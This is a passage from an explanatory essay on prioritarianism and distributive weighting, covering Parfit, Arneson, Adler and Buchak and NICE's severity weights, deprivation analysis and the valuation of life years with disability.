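Kemp and Van Doren raise a different concern, that researchers who choose parameters such as η on ethical grounds impose judgements the public may not share. They make the point about discounting, but it applies equally to income weights and to an unweighted sum, which sets η to zero between people alive today. They recommend making such choices visible, so that policymakers and the public can see what follows from each. Reporting an analysis's results both with and without weights would do that.

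## Giving more weight to people at lower levels of well-being

Income weights adjust for the fact that an extra dollar does more for a poor person, so they assign equal value to two gifts that would do equal good. Suppose a charity could arrange, at the same cost to itself, either $100 for a household with an income of $10,000 or $400 for a household with an income of $40,000. With η = 1, the two gifts raise well-being by the same amount, and their weighted values are equal. Anyone who still favors the gift to the poorer household needs a further reason, which for a prioritarian is that this household is worse off to begin with.

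The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known statement in a 1991 lecture. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, called it the Priority View and defined it as follows: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." He measured benefits in units of equal size, so that going from 9 to 10 does a person as much good as going from 99 to 100. We need this stipulation to ask whether the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

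This priority is added to the income weight. Only the income weight depends on the empirical claim that money does more good for poorer people, and that claim has exceptions. Some people are badly off partly because they benefit little from the resources they have, and a utilitarian who knows this will give the resources to someone else.

Arneson (2022), in *Prioritarianism*, compares two people, Dolores and Felicity. Dolores, whom he based on someone real, has been mentally ill since adolescence and homeless on and off for much of her adult life. Felicity is rich, accomplished and happy, and owns about a hundred yachts. You can give one of them a bowl of gelato. Dolores has bad teeth and will probably drop the bowl, so she would gain one unit of well-being, while Felicity would gain three. Without the gelato, Dolores's lifetime well-being is 800 and Felicity's is 10,000. Utilitarians have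 to choose Felicity. Arneson would choose Dolores, though he says he can only appeal to the reader's intuition.

The definition doesn't say how much more the benefit to the worse-off person matters. With the isoelastic function, Dolores gets the gelato if ε is above about 0.435. Favouring the worse-off person takes a much stronger priority in Parfit's own example, which he took from Thomas Nagel. A family can move to a city, where a disabled child would be at level 10 and a healthy one at 20, or to a suburb, where they would be at 9 and 25. The disabled child gains one unit from the city and the healthy child gains five from the suburb. The city is the better choice only if ε is above about 1.9, so a person could consistently give Dolores the gelato and still move to the suburb. Parfit thought we have to use our judgement about such trade-offs.

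### Why priority is not equality

An egalitarian would also give the gelato to Dolores, because this narrows the gap between her and Felicity. Someone who thinks what matters is whether people have enough would do the same if Dolores is below the threshold for having enough and Felicity isn't. Arneson separates this view from priority by imagining both people above the threshold with the same gap between them. The concern that people have enough then gives no reason to favour the worse-off person, but priority still does.

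Prioritarianism differs most clearly from egalitarianism when nobody can gain. The egalitarians who concerned Parfit most believe it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. If some people are blind and a disaster blinds everyone else, the inequality in sight disappears but nobody benefits. These egalitarians can say that the outcome is terrible overall, but they have to concede that it is better in one respect. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection, and thought it had great force but was not decisive. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts the implication, adding that equality isn't all that matters.

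Prioritarians see nothing good in the disaster, because they think an outcome gets better only when someone benefits. Parfit compared being badly off to living at high altitude. People there find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to Dolores would matter as much if Felicity had never existed.

He also imagined a world divided into two halves that don't know of each other. Half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and the alternative is to have everyone at 140. An egalitarian who prefers the alternative must object to inequality between people who have no contact. A prioritarian can prefer it because a gain of 40 for people at 100 outweighs a loss of 60 for people at 200. The isoelastic function gives this result if ε is above about 1.2.

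Ingmar Persson argued that the levelling-down objection also applies to prioritarians. Levelling down removes the benefits that matter least, so it raises the average moral value of the remaining benefits. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, replies that prioritarians care about the total moral value, which falls. A disaster might also raise the population's average height, but that wouldn't make the outcome better in any respect that prioritarians care about.

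Weber finds that one version of priority, which is easy to build by accident, can favour levelling down. It multiplies a person's whole gain or loss by a weight fixed at the level where the person started. Suppose the weight is 1 divided by the level, and someone rises from 4 to 16 and then falls back to 4. The gain scores 12 × 1/4 = 3 and the loss scores 12 × 1/16 = 0.75, so the total is a net improvement of 2.25 even though the person is back at 4. Weber shows that a series of such "improvements" can end in a levelled-down outcome. If the weight instead changes with every small step in the person's level, as it does with the function g, the rise and the fall cancel exactly.

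An objective's rankings may not show whether it is egalitarian or prioritarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) cites a theorem that any prioritarian ranking with a given g can also be written as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. In the earlier two-person example with ε = 1, (6, 16) is as good as both people having 9.80, or 19.6 in total. The actual total is 22, so the penalty is 2.4. For (4, 20), the total is 24 and the penalty is 6.1, which leaves 17.9. (6, 16) therefore still ranks higher. A prioritarian regards the penalty as a by-product of the arithmetic, while an egalitarian may regard it as a measure of something bad. Levelling down can reduce the penalty, which gives critics another way to press the levelling-down objection. Nils Holtug is among the philosophers who have answered them.

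### Adler's argument from claims

So far the case for priority has rested on intuitions about examples. In *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2013) argues for priority's central component, the Pigou-Dalton principle. He borrows Nagel's idea that each person has a claim in favour of any distribution that would make them better off, and holds that one distribution is more just than another if it deals more fairly with conflicting claims.

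A transfer of 3 units from someone at 10 to someone at 2 leaves them at 7 and 5. Each has 3 units at stake, so neither has the stronger claim on that ground. The recipient is worse off both before and after the transfer. If being worse off strengthens a claim, the recipient has the stronger claim, and no one besides these two people has a claim. Adler adds the condition that both people have been equally and sufficiently prudent, so that the recipient isn't to blame for being worse off.

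The argument is unlikely to persuade utilitarians, who will reject its premise that being worse off strengthens a claim. It is useful because it shows how little a person has to accept to be committed to the principle. Adler also concedes that two other popular ways of thinking about justice don't clearly support the principle, though he argues against both. One asks what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. The other, due to Temkin, considers the complaints that worse-off people have about inequality. Adler's more recent *Narrowly person-affecting axiology* (2024) ranks outcomes by the size and weight of people's gains and losses, and concludes only that such a ranking "plausibly" satisfies Pigou-Dalton.

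Two more conditions lead from that principle to a formula. Separability requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the levels of people who fare the same in both. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after sufficiently small changes in people's levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a ranking that satisfies Pareto, anonymity, Pigou-Dalton, separability and continuity must order outcomes by a prioritarian sum of g(u), in which g rises ever more slowly as u increases. A rule that gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, and uses the next worst-off person's level only to break ties, violates continuity.

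Adler accepts separability but calls it more contestable than Pigou-Dalton. Adler and Norheim emphasise its practical advantage, which is that an analyst can ignore everyone the choice doesn't affect. For example, a system that divides a grant between two clinics needs to know only how well off those clinics' patients are.

### Whole lives or the present moment

If a person's weight depends on their level of well-being, we have to choose the period over which to measure that level. Suppose lifetime well-being is the sum of well-being in the two halves of a life. Vera was at 9 in the first half of her life but is now ill and at 3. Tom was at 2 in his first half and is now at 5. Their lifetime totals are 12 and 7. We can now give one of them an extra unit. It should go to Vera if the weights depend on current levels, but to Tom if they depend on lifetime levels.

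Most prioritarians, including Arneson and Adler, use lifetime levels. One reason is that the momentary version applies the weighting within a life as well as between lives. With ε = 1, it ranks a life with well-being of 5 in each half above a life with 10 in one half and 2 in the other, even though the first life has less well-being overall. It is hard to see whom this ranking favours, since the same person lives both halves.

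But if priority depends on lifetime well-being, present suffering can count for little. Arneson compares saving Felicity from a broken leg with giving Dolores a great holiday in the Alps. If the benefits are equal, priority favours the holiday, because Dolores has the worse life overall. Parfit discusses a similar choice between treating a painful illness that sometimes afflicts the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor. The treatment would bring only slight relief, and everyone involved would prefer the holiday to that relief. Parfit didn't think it absurd to relieve the pain anyway, but he pointed out that this gives a smaller benefit to people who are better off. Someone who chooses it is therefore giving priority to urgent needs, which is a different view from giving priority to worse-off people.

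Designers often make this choice by default. A system with data only on current income or symptoms can't distinguish Vera from someone who has been at 3 all her life, so it applies the momentary version whether or not its designers intended that.

### Weights that depend on rank

Lara Buchak agrees with prioritarians that benefits to the worse-off matter more and that inequality isn't bad in itself. But Buchak (2022), in *Relative priority*, holds that the extra weight comes from being worse off than other people, not from being at a low level. Her rule sorts people from worst-off to best-off and multiplies each person's well-being by a weight for their position:

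W = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the level of whoever is worst off, and each λ is smaller than the one before. She compares this to a chain whose strength depends mostly on its weaker links. Strengthening one link doesn't change the strength of another, but it may change how much the other contributes to the strength of the chain. She thinks a society's goodness likewise depends more closely on how its worse-off members fare.

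With a weight of 3 on the worse-off person and 1 on the other, the two-person example gives 34 for (6, 16), 32 for (4, 20) and 27 for (5, 12). The rule picks (6, 16), but it would switch to (4, 20) if the worse-off person's weight were less than twice the other's. Like any rule with positive weights, it never levels down by picking (5, 12). The category weights discussed earlier gave the same totals, but those totals changed when A and B traded places. Rank weights still give 34 and 32 after the trade, because the larger weight moves to whoever is worse off.

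Adding 10 to everyone's level doesn't change the choice either (the scores become 74 and 72), though it did under the isoelastic rule with ε = 1. The drawback is that rank weights ignore the size of the gap between people. A small gain to someone at 15 counts three times as much as the same gain to someone at 16, and the ratio is the same when the levels are 1 and 1,000.

Rank weights also violate separability. Buchak gives a case with three people, in which the choice is between Ann at 125 with Bob at 200 and Ann at 100 with Bob at 300. Cecil's level is the same either way. Using weights of 5, 3 and 1:

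| Cecil's level | Ann 125, Bob 200 | Ann 100, Bob 300 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,275 | 1,250 | Ann 125, Bob 200 |
| 0 | 575 | 600 | Ann 100, Bob 300 |

When Cecil is at 0, he gets the largest weight, and the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's falls from 5:1 to 3:1. The choice therefore depends on Cecil's level even though it doesn't affect him, and even if he lives on a continent unknown to Ann and Bob.

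Buchak replies that "better" always means better for some group. Which option is better for Ann and Bob doesn't depend on Cecil, but which is better for all three unsurprisingly does. The reply is coherent, but someone still has to decide which group matters. A system choosing which of two patients gets a treatment could reach different answers depending on whether it ranks them among the patients of their hospital or among those of the whole country. Prioritarians don't have this problem, since the weights they use don't depend on who else is in the database.

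Buchak supports relative rank by citing Temkin's observation that a typical poor person in the United States is well off by historical standards, but moves us because of how she fares compared with others in her society. A prioritarian can answer that being poor among rich people brings powerlessness and loss of respect, which lower her well-being directly. Buchak counts such effects as part of a person's level, so the example doesn't clearly favour her view. She also allows a hybrid that applies rank weights to g(u), for people who think both rank and absolute level matter.

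### The scale of well-being

Buchak's main objection to ordinary prioritarianism is that it requires a measure of well-being that may not exist. As the two-person example showed, the isoelastic function's results depend on where the scale's zero is. The position of the zero also affects who gets the gelato. If we move it so that everyone's level is 10,000 units higher, Dolores gets the gelato only if ε is above about 1.8, instead of 0.435, although nothing in either life has changed.

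John Broome and David McCarthy have raised a related problem about how we could tell whether we believe in priority. Suppose we think it better for two people both to be moderately happy than for one to be very happy and the other unhappy. Perhaps benefits matter more at lower levels. Or perhaps going from unhappy to moderately happy is a larger benefit than going from moderately happy to very happy, in which case a utilitarian would agree with us. We can't tell which explanation is right from our judgements about distributions alone, so without an independent way to measure well-being, it is hard to use those judgements as evidence against utilitarianism.

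Adler has proposed constructing the measure from people's preferences between gambles over whole life histories, including the lives of others, with the zero set at non-existence. This would supply what the isoelastic function needs, but only if attitudes to gambles reveal how good a life is, an assumption that Sen questioned in Harsanyi's theorem. It also requires comparing a life with no life at all, and some philosophers doubt that this makes sense.

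A prioritarian can avoid relying on a natural zero by using a different function, such as g(u) = −e^(−βu). The priority weight then depends on the difference between two people's levels, not their ratio. With β = 0.1, a small benefit to someone counts about 2.7 times as much as the same benefit to someone 10 units higher, wherever the zero is. The value of β depends on the unit of well-being, so doubling every number means halving β. The objection is therefore strong against the isoelastic function but weaker against prioritarianism in general, which doesn't need a natural zero but still needs comparisons of levels between people.

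Anyone who says that Dolores is worse off than Felicity is comparing their well-being, and rough comparisons may be enough. A designer can set the zero of the well-being scale at several defensible points and check whether the recommended option changes. If it does, the recommendation depends on the scale as much as on any moral judgement, and the designer should say so.

Even with an agreed scale, the data may be missing. *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's book on the subject, notes that a standard evaluation of a health treatment needs only the average improvement in quality of life. Adler's method needs the quality of life of everyone affected, with and without the treatment, and even the average is unavailable for many treatments.

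### Whether priority wastes well-being

Giving Dolores the gelato produces one unit of well-being when three were available. A utilitarian can fairly ask what justifies losing the other two. Prioritarians can't cite greater equality, since they don't value it for its own sake, and nobody experiences the extra moral value that the formula assigns to Dolores's unit. A stronger priority allows larger losses. With ε = 1, one unit for Dolores outweighs up to 12.5 units for Felicity, and with ε = 2, up to nearly 160.

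Arneson answers that Felicity's greater enjoyment is a real reason to give her the gelato, but that a stronger reason outweighs it. Calling the forgone units a waste assumes that the aim was to produce as many units as possible, which is the point in dispute. The prioritarian formula also satisfies the Pareto principle, so it allows a loss of well-being only when someone at a lower level gains. If Dolores would gain nothing from the gelato, Felicity gets it.

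This shows that priority is consistent, but not that the intuition behind it is reliable. We are used to thinking about food and money, which usually do more good for people who have little, so we may imagine equal resources even when an example stipulates equal benefits. Buchak suggests checking this by first considering how much a daily sandwich helps someone who is constantly hungry, then asking what would improve this person's life by the same amount if they already had enough to eat but had a badly paid job and a minor ailment. The change would have to be very large, perhaps a cure together with a drastic rise in pay. Once she has a change that really seems equivalent, Buchak finds it hard to believe that the sandwich has more moral value.

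Buchak applies the test to one person in two situations, and a prioritarian has to say that the sandwich matters more, even though the person would have equally strong reasons to want either benefit. This consequence is awkward, and more seriously so in risky choices, where *Another defence of the priority view* (Parfit, 2012) responds to objections of this kind. When two different people compete for the benefits, Buchak too would help the hungry one first, because that person is worse off. So the test weakens the case for weighting by absolute level more than it weakens the case for giving up some total well-being to help the worse-off. It is also a reason to be cautious about how steep the weights should be, since part of what feels like priority may be that a sandwich does more good for a hungry person.

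## Weights for severe illness and deprivation in health care

Health services usually measure benefits in QALYs, so they can compare patients without first converting money into well-being. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) appraises new medicines for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Its current manual gives an additional QALY the same weight whoever receives it, "except in specific circumstances". An older NICE guide, *The reference case*, contained the same rule without the exception.

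To calculate QALYs, analysts multiply the time patients spend in each state of health by a number called a utility, which is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Four years at 0.5 and two years at 1 both come to 2 QALYs. Patients describe their health on a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The utilities come from a sample of the public, who judge how good or bad each state is. The same utilities apply to everyone, so a QALY isn't worth more when it goes to a rich patient, as it could be if NICE valued health by what each patient would pay for it. NICE also ignores productivity, so it doesn't value a medicine more highly for returning people to well-paid work.

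The usual case for equal weights starts from a fixed budget, in which money spent on a new medicine can't be spent on other care. If every QALY counts the same, comparing the cost per QALY shows where the money would produce the most health. *NICE's new methods* adds that this approach is fair because it gives due weight to the patients who lose care as well as those who gain it. The patients who would lose care often don't know it, so they can't campaign the way people waiting for a new medicine can.

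*Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate, based on spending in 2008/09, that the NHS produced one QALY for every £12,936. At that rate, funding a medicine that costs £40,000 per QALY takes about three QALYs from other patients for each one the medicine provides. Some of those patients may be severely ill too, but NICE applies its severity weights only to the gains from the medicine under appraisal.

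### How NICE measures severity

The first large exception to equal weights was an end-of-life rule, which NICE used from 2009. It gave a weight of about 1.7 to medicines that added at least three months to the lives of patients expected to live less than two years. NICE's *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021) proposed dropping the rule. NICE had found evidence that society gives extra value to health gains in very severe disease, but none that it values treatment at the end of life over other treatment. The rule had also mainly covered cancer drugs. Severity weights replaced it in January 2022.

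Wailoo (2024), in *Technical Support Document 23*, explains the calculation. Let Q_h be the QALYs that people of the patients' age and sex can expect over the rest of their lives, and Q_c the QALYs that the patients can expect with current NHS care. Then

absolute shortfall = Q_h − Q_c

proportional shortfall = (Q_h − Q_c) / Q_h

In Wailoo's example, 20-year-olds would normally live to 80 in full health, but a disease reduces their quality of life to 0.5 and they die at 70. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, so the absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 58%. In a real appraisal, NICE discounts future QALYs by 3.5% a year, which reduces the 25 to roughly 12 and the 60 to roughly 25, so the absolute shortfall is about 13.

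| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 85% | Below 12 QALYs |
| 1.2 | 85% to just under 95% | 12 to just under 18 QALYs |
| 1.7 | 95% or more | 18 QALYs or more |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. The 20-year-olds therefore get 1.2, on the strength of their absolute shortfall alone.

Using both measures lets people of different ages qualify. A five-year-old can have more than 12.5 discounted QALYs left and still get a weight of 1.2, because a healthy child of that age can expect many more. From about 62, people have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left even in normal health, so in practice they can qualify only through the proportional measure.

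Like a priority weight, the severity weight rises as patients' prospects worsen. But it is a category weight, because every patient in the appraised group gets the weight for the group's average shortfall. It also ignores past health. Someone who has been ill since childhood gets the same weight as someone of the same age, sex and outlook who fell ill last week. Most prioritarians, who compare whole lives, would give the first person a higher weight.

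Another difference is that the weight doesn't fall as patients get better. Suppose a healthy person can expect 20 QALYs, one disease leaves patients with 1, and another leaves them with 10. A cure for the first disease gets a weight of 1.7 on all 19 QALYs gained, including those from 10 to 20. A cure for the second brings only the gain from 10 to 20, which gets a weight of 1. Weber found that fixing a weight at the starting level in this way could favour levelling down. A smooth function g would value the gain from 10 to 20 equally in both groups.

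### The price of a weighted QALY

A medicine that costs £40,000 per QALY counts as costing £40,000 / 1.2 = £33,333 with the lower severity weight and £40,000 / 1.7 = £23,529 with the higher one. NICE's committees compare the result with a standard range of £25,000 to £35,000. Without a weight, this medicine is above the range and too expensive by the usual standard. A weight of 1.2 brings it inside the range, where the committee has to use its judgement, and a weight of 1.7 puts it below the range.

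The range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, so a weight of 1.2 would not have brought the same medicine inside it. NICE (2025) expected the increase to allow three to five more recommendations a year, on top of about 70. The government decided on the increase, and has since given ministers a limited power to set the standard threshold themselves (UK government, 2026).

Multiplying QALYs by a weight has the same effect as raising the cost threshold by that factor. At the top of its standard range, NICE can accept £35,000 for an ordinary QALY, £42,000 with a weight of 1.2 and £59,500 with a weight of 1.7. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000, equivalent to a weight of roughly four to nine. The reason it gives is that developing medicines and gathering evidence are difficult for very small groups of patients, not that those patients are worse off.

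Because the weights rise in steps, a small difference in health can have a large effect on the price considered acceptable for a treatment. Suppose patients would have 15 QALYs if they were healthy and have 0.75 with current care. Their proportional shortfall is 95%, which gives a weight of 1.7. If current care gave them 0.76 QALYs, equivalent to about four more days in full health, the shortfall would be 94.9% and the weight 1.2. The highest acceptable price per QALY would then fall from £59,500 to £42,000.

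Steps also have an advantage, because errors in the estimates matter only if they move a medicine across a cut-off. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026), in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?*, recalculated 39 past decisions with a new set of utilities, and the severity weight changed in only one. With a smooth function, all 39 weights would probably have changed a little. Steps therefore suit an institution that wants stable decisions, but they concentrate the errors on patients near a cut-off.

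### Who gained and who lost from the change

*The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights* (Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, 2026) examines 555 appraisal decisions, 464 made under NICE's end-of-life rule and 91 under its severity weights, up to August 2024. For each decision, the researchers worked out how the other rule would have treated the medicine. NICE funded the work and employs four of the six authors, who had access to confidential appraisal documents that outsiders can't check.

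| Severity weight | Before 2022: met end-of-life rule | Before 2022: didn't meet it | Since 2022: would have met it | Since 2022: wouldn't have met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 283 | 1 | 58 |
| 1.2 | 58 | 77 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.7 | 16 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| Decisions | 81 | 382 | 22 | 69 |

Most medicines that met the old end-of-life rule still get extra weight, but less than before. Of the 81 earlier decisions, 58 would have had their weight reduced from about 1.7 to 1.2, and seven would have lost the extra weight. The medicines that gained were for people who were severely ill but not close to death, or whose treatment didn't extend life by three months. About a quarter of the earlier decisions outside the end-of-life rule would have gained extra weight, and 11 of the 69 recent ones did.

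The only recent medicine to lose all its extra weight was a combination of dabrafenib and trametinib for an advanced lung cancer. The patients' proportional shortfall was just below 85%. Their QALYs would probably have counted about 1.7 times under the old rule, and now count once.

The change also moved weight towards younger patients. With one exception, a drug for babies and young children with spinal muscular atrophy, every earlier end-of-life decision concerned patients whose average age was at least 37. Absolute shortfalls of 18 QALYs or more occurred only where the patients' starting age was below 20. Proportional shortfall averaged about 55% in groups under 40 and peaked soon after 60, so the combined rule doesn't simply favour the young. Still, children can reach its highest weight much more easily than they could qualify under the old rule.

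NICE intended the change to be cost-neutral and chose the cut-offs and weights to keep the average weight per decision about the same. The average severity weight was 1.116 for the earlier decisions and 1.125 for the recent ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wailoo and colleagues conclude that the change was approximately neutral.

That conclusion depends on what neutrality means. The average treats each decision as equally costly, although one medicine may go to fifty patients and another to fifty thousand. The comparison also involves two different sets of medicines. If the 22 recent medicines that would have met the end-of-life rule had received a weight of 1.7 and the other 69 a weight of 1, the average would have been about 1.17. The recent medicines therefore got about a quarter less extra weight than the old rule would have given them. This is weak evidence of a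 real reduction, because the sample is small and the researchers had to judge eligibility for the old rule in hindsight. Still, a stable average can be consistent with the drug industry's complaint that the new rule is less generous.

The industry's trade body, ABPI, reports that 72% of eligible topics received no severity weight. Among cancer topics, 59% received none, and 34% of those would have met the end-of-life criteria. That is about a fifth of all cancer topics, compared with the one medicine in 22 that Wailoo and colleagues found. ABPI counts topics rather than decisions and looks at a different set of appraisals, which may explain part of the gap. Its members also benefit from higher prices, and NICE has an interest in showing that its method works.

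According to the research organisation OHE, health agencies in many countries take severity into account and in some cases formally apply a higher threshold or weight. Pharmaphorum's *A step forward, but not the finish line* describes how Spain considers severity and ethical and social factors alongside cost-effectiveness. An agency can consider severity as a separate criterion without multiplying anyone's QALYs by a weight. This avoids sudden jumps at a cut-off, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether two equally ill groups received the same priority.

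### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Severity weights depend on how ill patients are, not on their social position. A standard appraisal can't show whether a medicine would widen or narrow the gap in health between rich and poor areas. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis estimates this by calculating how much each social group gains and loses.

The method in NICE's *Support document* (2025) starts with the Index of Multiple Deprivation, which combines several kinds of disadvantage into a ranking of areas. Analysts use it to divide the population into five groups. They estimate how many people in each group have the disease, what share would take the medicine and how much each patient would benefit. NICE tells them to assume equal uptake unless they have evidence of a difference. Multiplying these figures gives the QALYs gained in each group.

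Analysts next estimate what other patients lose. They divide the medicine's total extra cost by the threshold to get the QALYs the money would have produced elsewhere, then split this loss among the five groups. NICE assumes by default that each group bears 20% of it, but analysts must also test two gradients in which more deprived groups lose more. In the steeper one, the shares run from 24% for the most deprived group to 16% for the least deprived. Analysts then subtract each group's loss from its gain to get the net effect.

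A hypothetical medicine costs £22.5 million and produces 1,000 QALYs, mostly in deprived areas. At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, funding it means the NHS gives up 900 QALYs elsewhere.

| Group | QALYs gained | Net effect, equal losses | Net effect, steeper gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 300 | +120 | +84 |
| Second | 250 | +70 | +52 |
| Middle | 200 | +20 | +20 |
| Fourth | 150 | −30 | −12 |
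| Least deprived fifth | 100 | −80 | −44 |
| Total | 1,000 | +100 | +100 |

The medicine improves total health and narrows the gap under both assumptions, but the difference between the top and bottom groups falls from 200 to 128 when deprived patients bear more of the loss. Some studies suggest that they do, though others argue that those studies' limitations exaggerate the effect.

The threshold matters even more. If the NHS produces a QALY for £12,936, the £22.5 million would have bought about 1,740 QALYs elsewhere, or 348 per group. Every group would lose overall, including the most deprived, which would gain 300 QALYs but lose 348. A medicine used mainly by poor patients can therefore worsen the health of poor people as a group if it costs enough.

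### Why NICE won't weight QALYs by deprivation

An analyst could also give extra weight to the net effects in deprived groups. Suppose the same medicine cost £26.25 million. With a threshold of £25,000 per QALY and the loss shared equally among the five groups, total health would fall by 50 QALYs. Weights of 1.5 for the most deprived fifth and 1.25 for the second most deprived would turn this into a weighted gain of 5 QALYs. Alternatively, the analyst could apply an Atkinson function to the levels of health in the five groups.

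NICE prohibits both. Since May 2025, companies have been able to submit a distributional analysis as optional supporting evidence, but the results must not weight people differently because of their social characteristics. NICE's *Health inequalities modular update consultation* (2025) argues that the value of reducing an inequality may depend on its causes, the groups it affects and the quality of the evidence, and that these vary too much between medicines for one set of weights. It also cites the widely different results of studies of how much weight the public would support.

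Committees can adjust the threshold instead. They can accept a higher cost per QALY for a medicine that would substantially reduce health inequality, or require a lower one for a medicine that would substantially increase it. They should do this only in exceptional circumstances. They have less room to move the threshold when the evidence is weaker, but can be more flexible if it is weak because social barriers kept people out of care or research.

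One respondent to the consultation objected that this is an implicit form of weighting. NICE replied that it isn't equivalent to a fixed weight, because each committee makes a complex judgement about the case. That is true, but each judgement still implies a weight. A committee that accepts £42,000 per QALY because of inequality, when it would otherwise have stopped at £35,000, has valued the medicine's QALYs at 1.2 times the usual rate. The flexible approach lets this weight vary from case to case and makes it less likely that anyone will calculate it.

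Uncertainty about the right number doesn't by itself justify the prohibition either. When NICE proposed the severity weights, it was still planning research on how much extra weight society would give to severe disease, and it set the weights largely by matching the average weight under the old rule. It could have adopted provisional deprivation weights in a similar way, as some respondents suggested.

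A better argument against a weight for deprivation is that it would be poorly targeted. NICE recommends a medicine for everyone with the relevant condition, and it won't consider evidence that the medicine is cost-effective for one social group alone. The weight would therefore favour treatments for diseases that are more common in poor areas, including when the patients are rich. Poor patients with diseases more common among the rich would be at a disadvantage. Severity weights are better targeted because they depend on the illness that the medicine treats.

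Companies have made little use of the new option. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, reports only two cases in which a company submitted a distributional analysis and a committee published its view. The first was pembrolizumab for cervical cancer, a disease that is more common and kills more people in deprived areas. The committee criticised the analysis for using too broad a group of patients and not testing its assumptions, but accepted that the drug could reduce inequality and said it could take this into account in the threshold. The second was zanidatamab for biliary tract cancer. The committee found little difference between rich and poor areas and few eligible patients, and concluded the effect on inequality would be negligible.

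NICE says that two cases in just over a year are consistent with a policy meant for exceptional circumstances, and that companies need time to collect the data. Distributional analyses had already informed its appraisals of exa-cel, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease and beta-thalassaemia. The York researchers who developed the method expected it to make a "modest but real difference" to funding decisions (Centre for Health Economics, *CHE's health inequality methods used in NICE technology evaluation*, 2025), but two cases are too few to tell whether they were right.

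How evidence reaches the committees may matter more than the number of cases. Companies choose whether to submit an analysis, and they have no reason to submit one showing that their medicine widens inequality. Unless NICE finds such medicines itself, the threshold will mostly move upwards. Respondents warned that this would bias the system and increase costs, and NICE says it is investigating how to identify these medicines without creating too much work.

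### Disability and the value of added years

Treating QALYs equally is different from treating people equally. Suppose a treatment costs £240,000 per patient and gives each one ten more years of life. Patients who will be in full health gain 10 QALYs, at £24,000 per QALY (ignoring discounting). Patients who have a permanent disability with a utility of 0.6 gain 6 QALYs, at £40,000 per QALY. By the usual standard, the treatment is good value for the first group and too expensive for the second, although it saves both from the same early death.

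One objection to this result is that the utilities are wrong. They come from the general public, and people who have never lived with a disability may imagine it to be worse than it is. If so, the remedy is more accurate utilities. Another objection applies even if the utilities are accurate. On this view, a disabled person has as much reason to want to go on living as anyone else, and loses everything by dying. It is therefore unfair for a condition that already makes someone's life harder to also make that life count as less worth saving.

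Severity weights don't solve the problem. If both groups will die soon without treatment, both may get a weight of 1.7, and the totals become 10.2 for the disabled group and 17 for the other. To make the totals equal, the disabled group's weight would have to be about 1.67 times the other group's. With NICE's three weights, that can happen only if the disabled group gets 1.7 and the other gets 1.

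Defenders of the QALY can reply that NICE compares medicines for groups of patients and doesn't choose between a disabled and a non-disabled person who need the same drug. This limits the effect but doesn't remove it for people whose illness causes lasting disability. A system that ranked individual patients by the QALYs they would gain, as in the hospital triage example, would apply the difference directly to each patient.

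A stronger reply is that the low utility also raises the value assigned to treatments that improve disabled people's lives. If a condition has a utility of 0.6, a year of complete relief is worth 0.4 QALYs. Raising the utility to 0.75 would increase the value of ten added years with the condition from 6 QALYs to 7.5, but it would reduce the value of a year's relief to 0.25 QALYs, so the cost per QALY of relief would rise by 60%.

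Something close to this happened in August 2026, when NICE adopted new utilities that are generally closer to 1 than the old ones. In an analysis cited by NICE, the cost per QALY of medicines that don't extend life rose by an average of 59%. A change that gives more value to keeping people alive with an illness can thus make it harder to fund treatments that relieve the illness.

The equal value of life years is an alternative meant to avoid this trade-off. Analysts count every year of added life as a full year, whatever the patient's disability, and use the ordinary utilities only for improvements in years the patient would have lived anyway. Both groups in the example then gain 10, and relieving the disability still has value.

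The drawback is that this method can give the same year two different values. Suppose one drug gives disabled patients ten more years at a utility of 0.6, and a second drug then raises those years to full health. The first drug scores 10. Once the first drug is part of normal care, the second scores 10 × 0.4 = 4, for a total of 14. A single drug that did both would score only 10, though the patients would end up in the same position. The method also gives equal scores to two drugs that each add ten years, even if one leaves patients at 0.6 and the other restores them to full health, though patients would clearly prefer the one that restores full health.

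An appraisal could count disability as full health while still deducting for side effects and untreated symptoms. But when a disease causes both the disability and the symptoms, it is hard to say which losses to deduct. The appraisal can instead report ordinary QALYs and equal-value years side by side. If a treatment passes on only one measure, the committee can see that its decision depends on how it values additional years lived with a disability.

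## Putting the worst-off person or group first

However steep the priority weight, enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. With ε = 2, a small benefit to someone at level 4 counts as much as 25 benefits of the same size to people at level 20, so 26 would outweigh it. Under maximin, no number of benefits to others can make up for a loss to the worst-off person or group.

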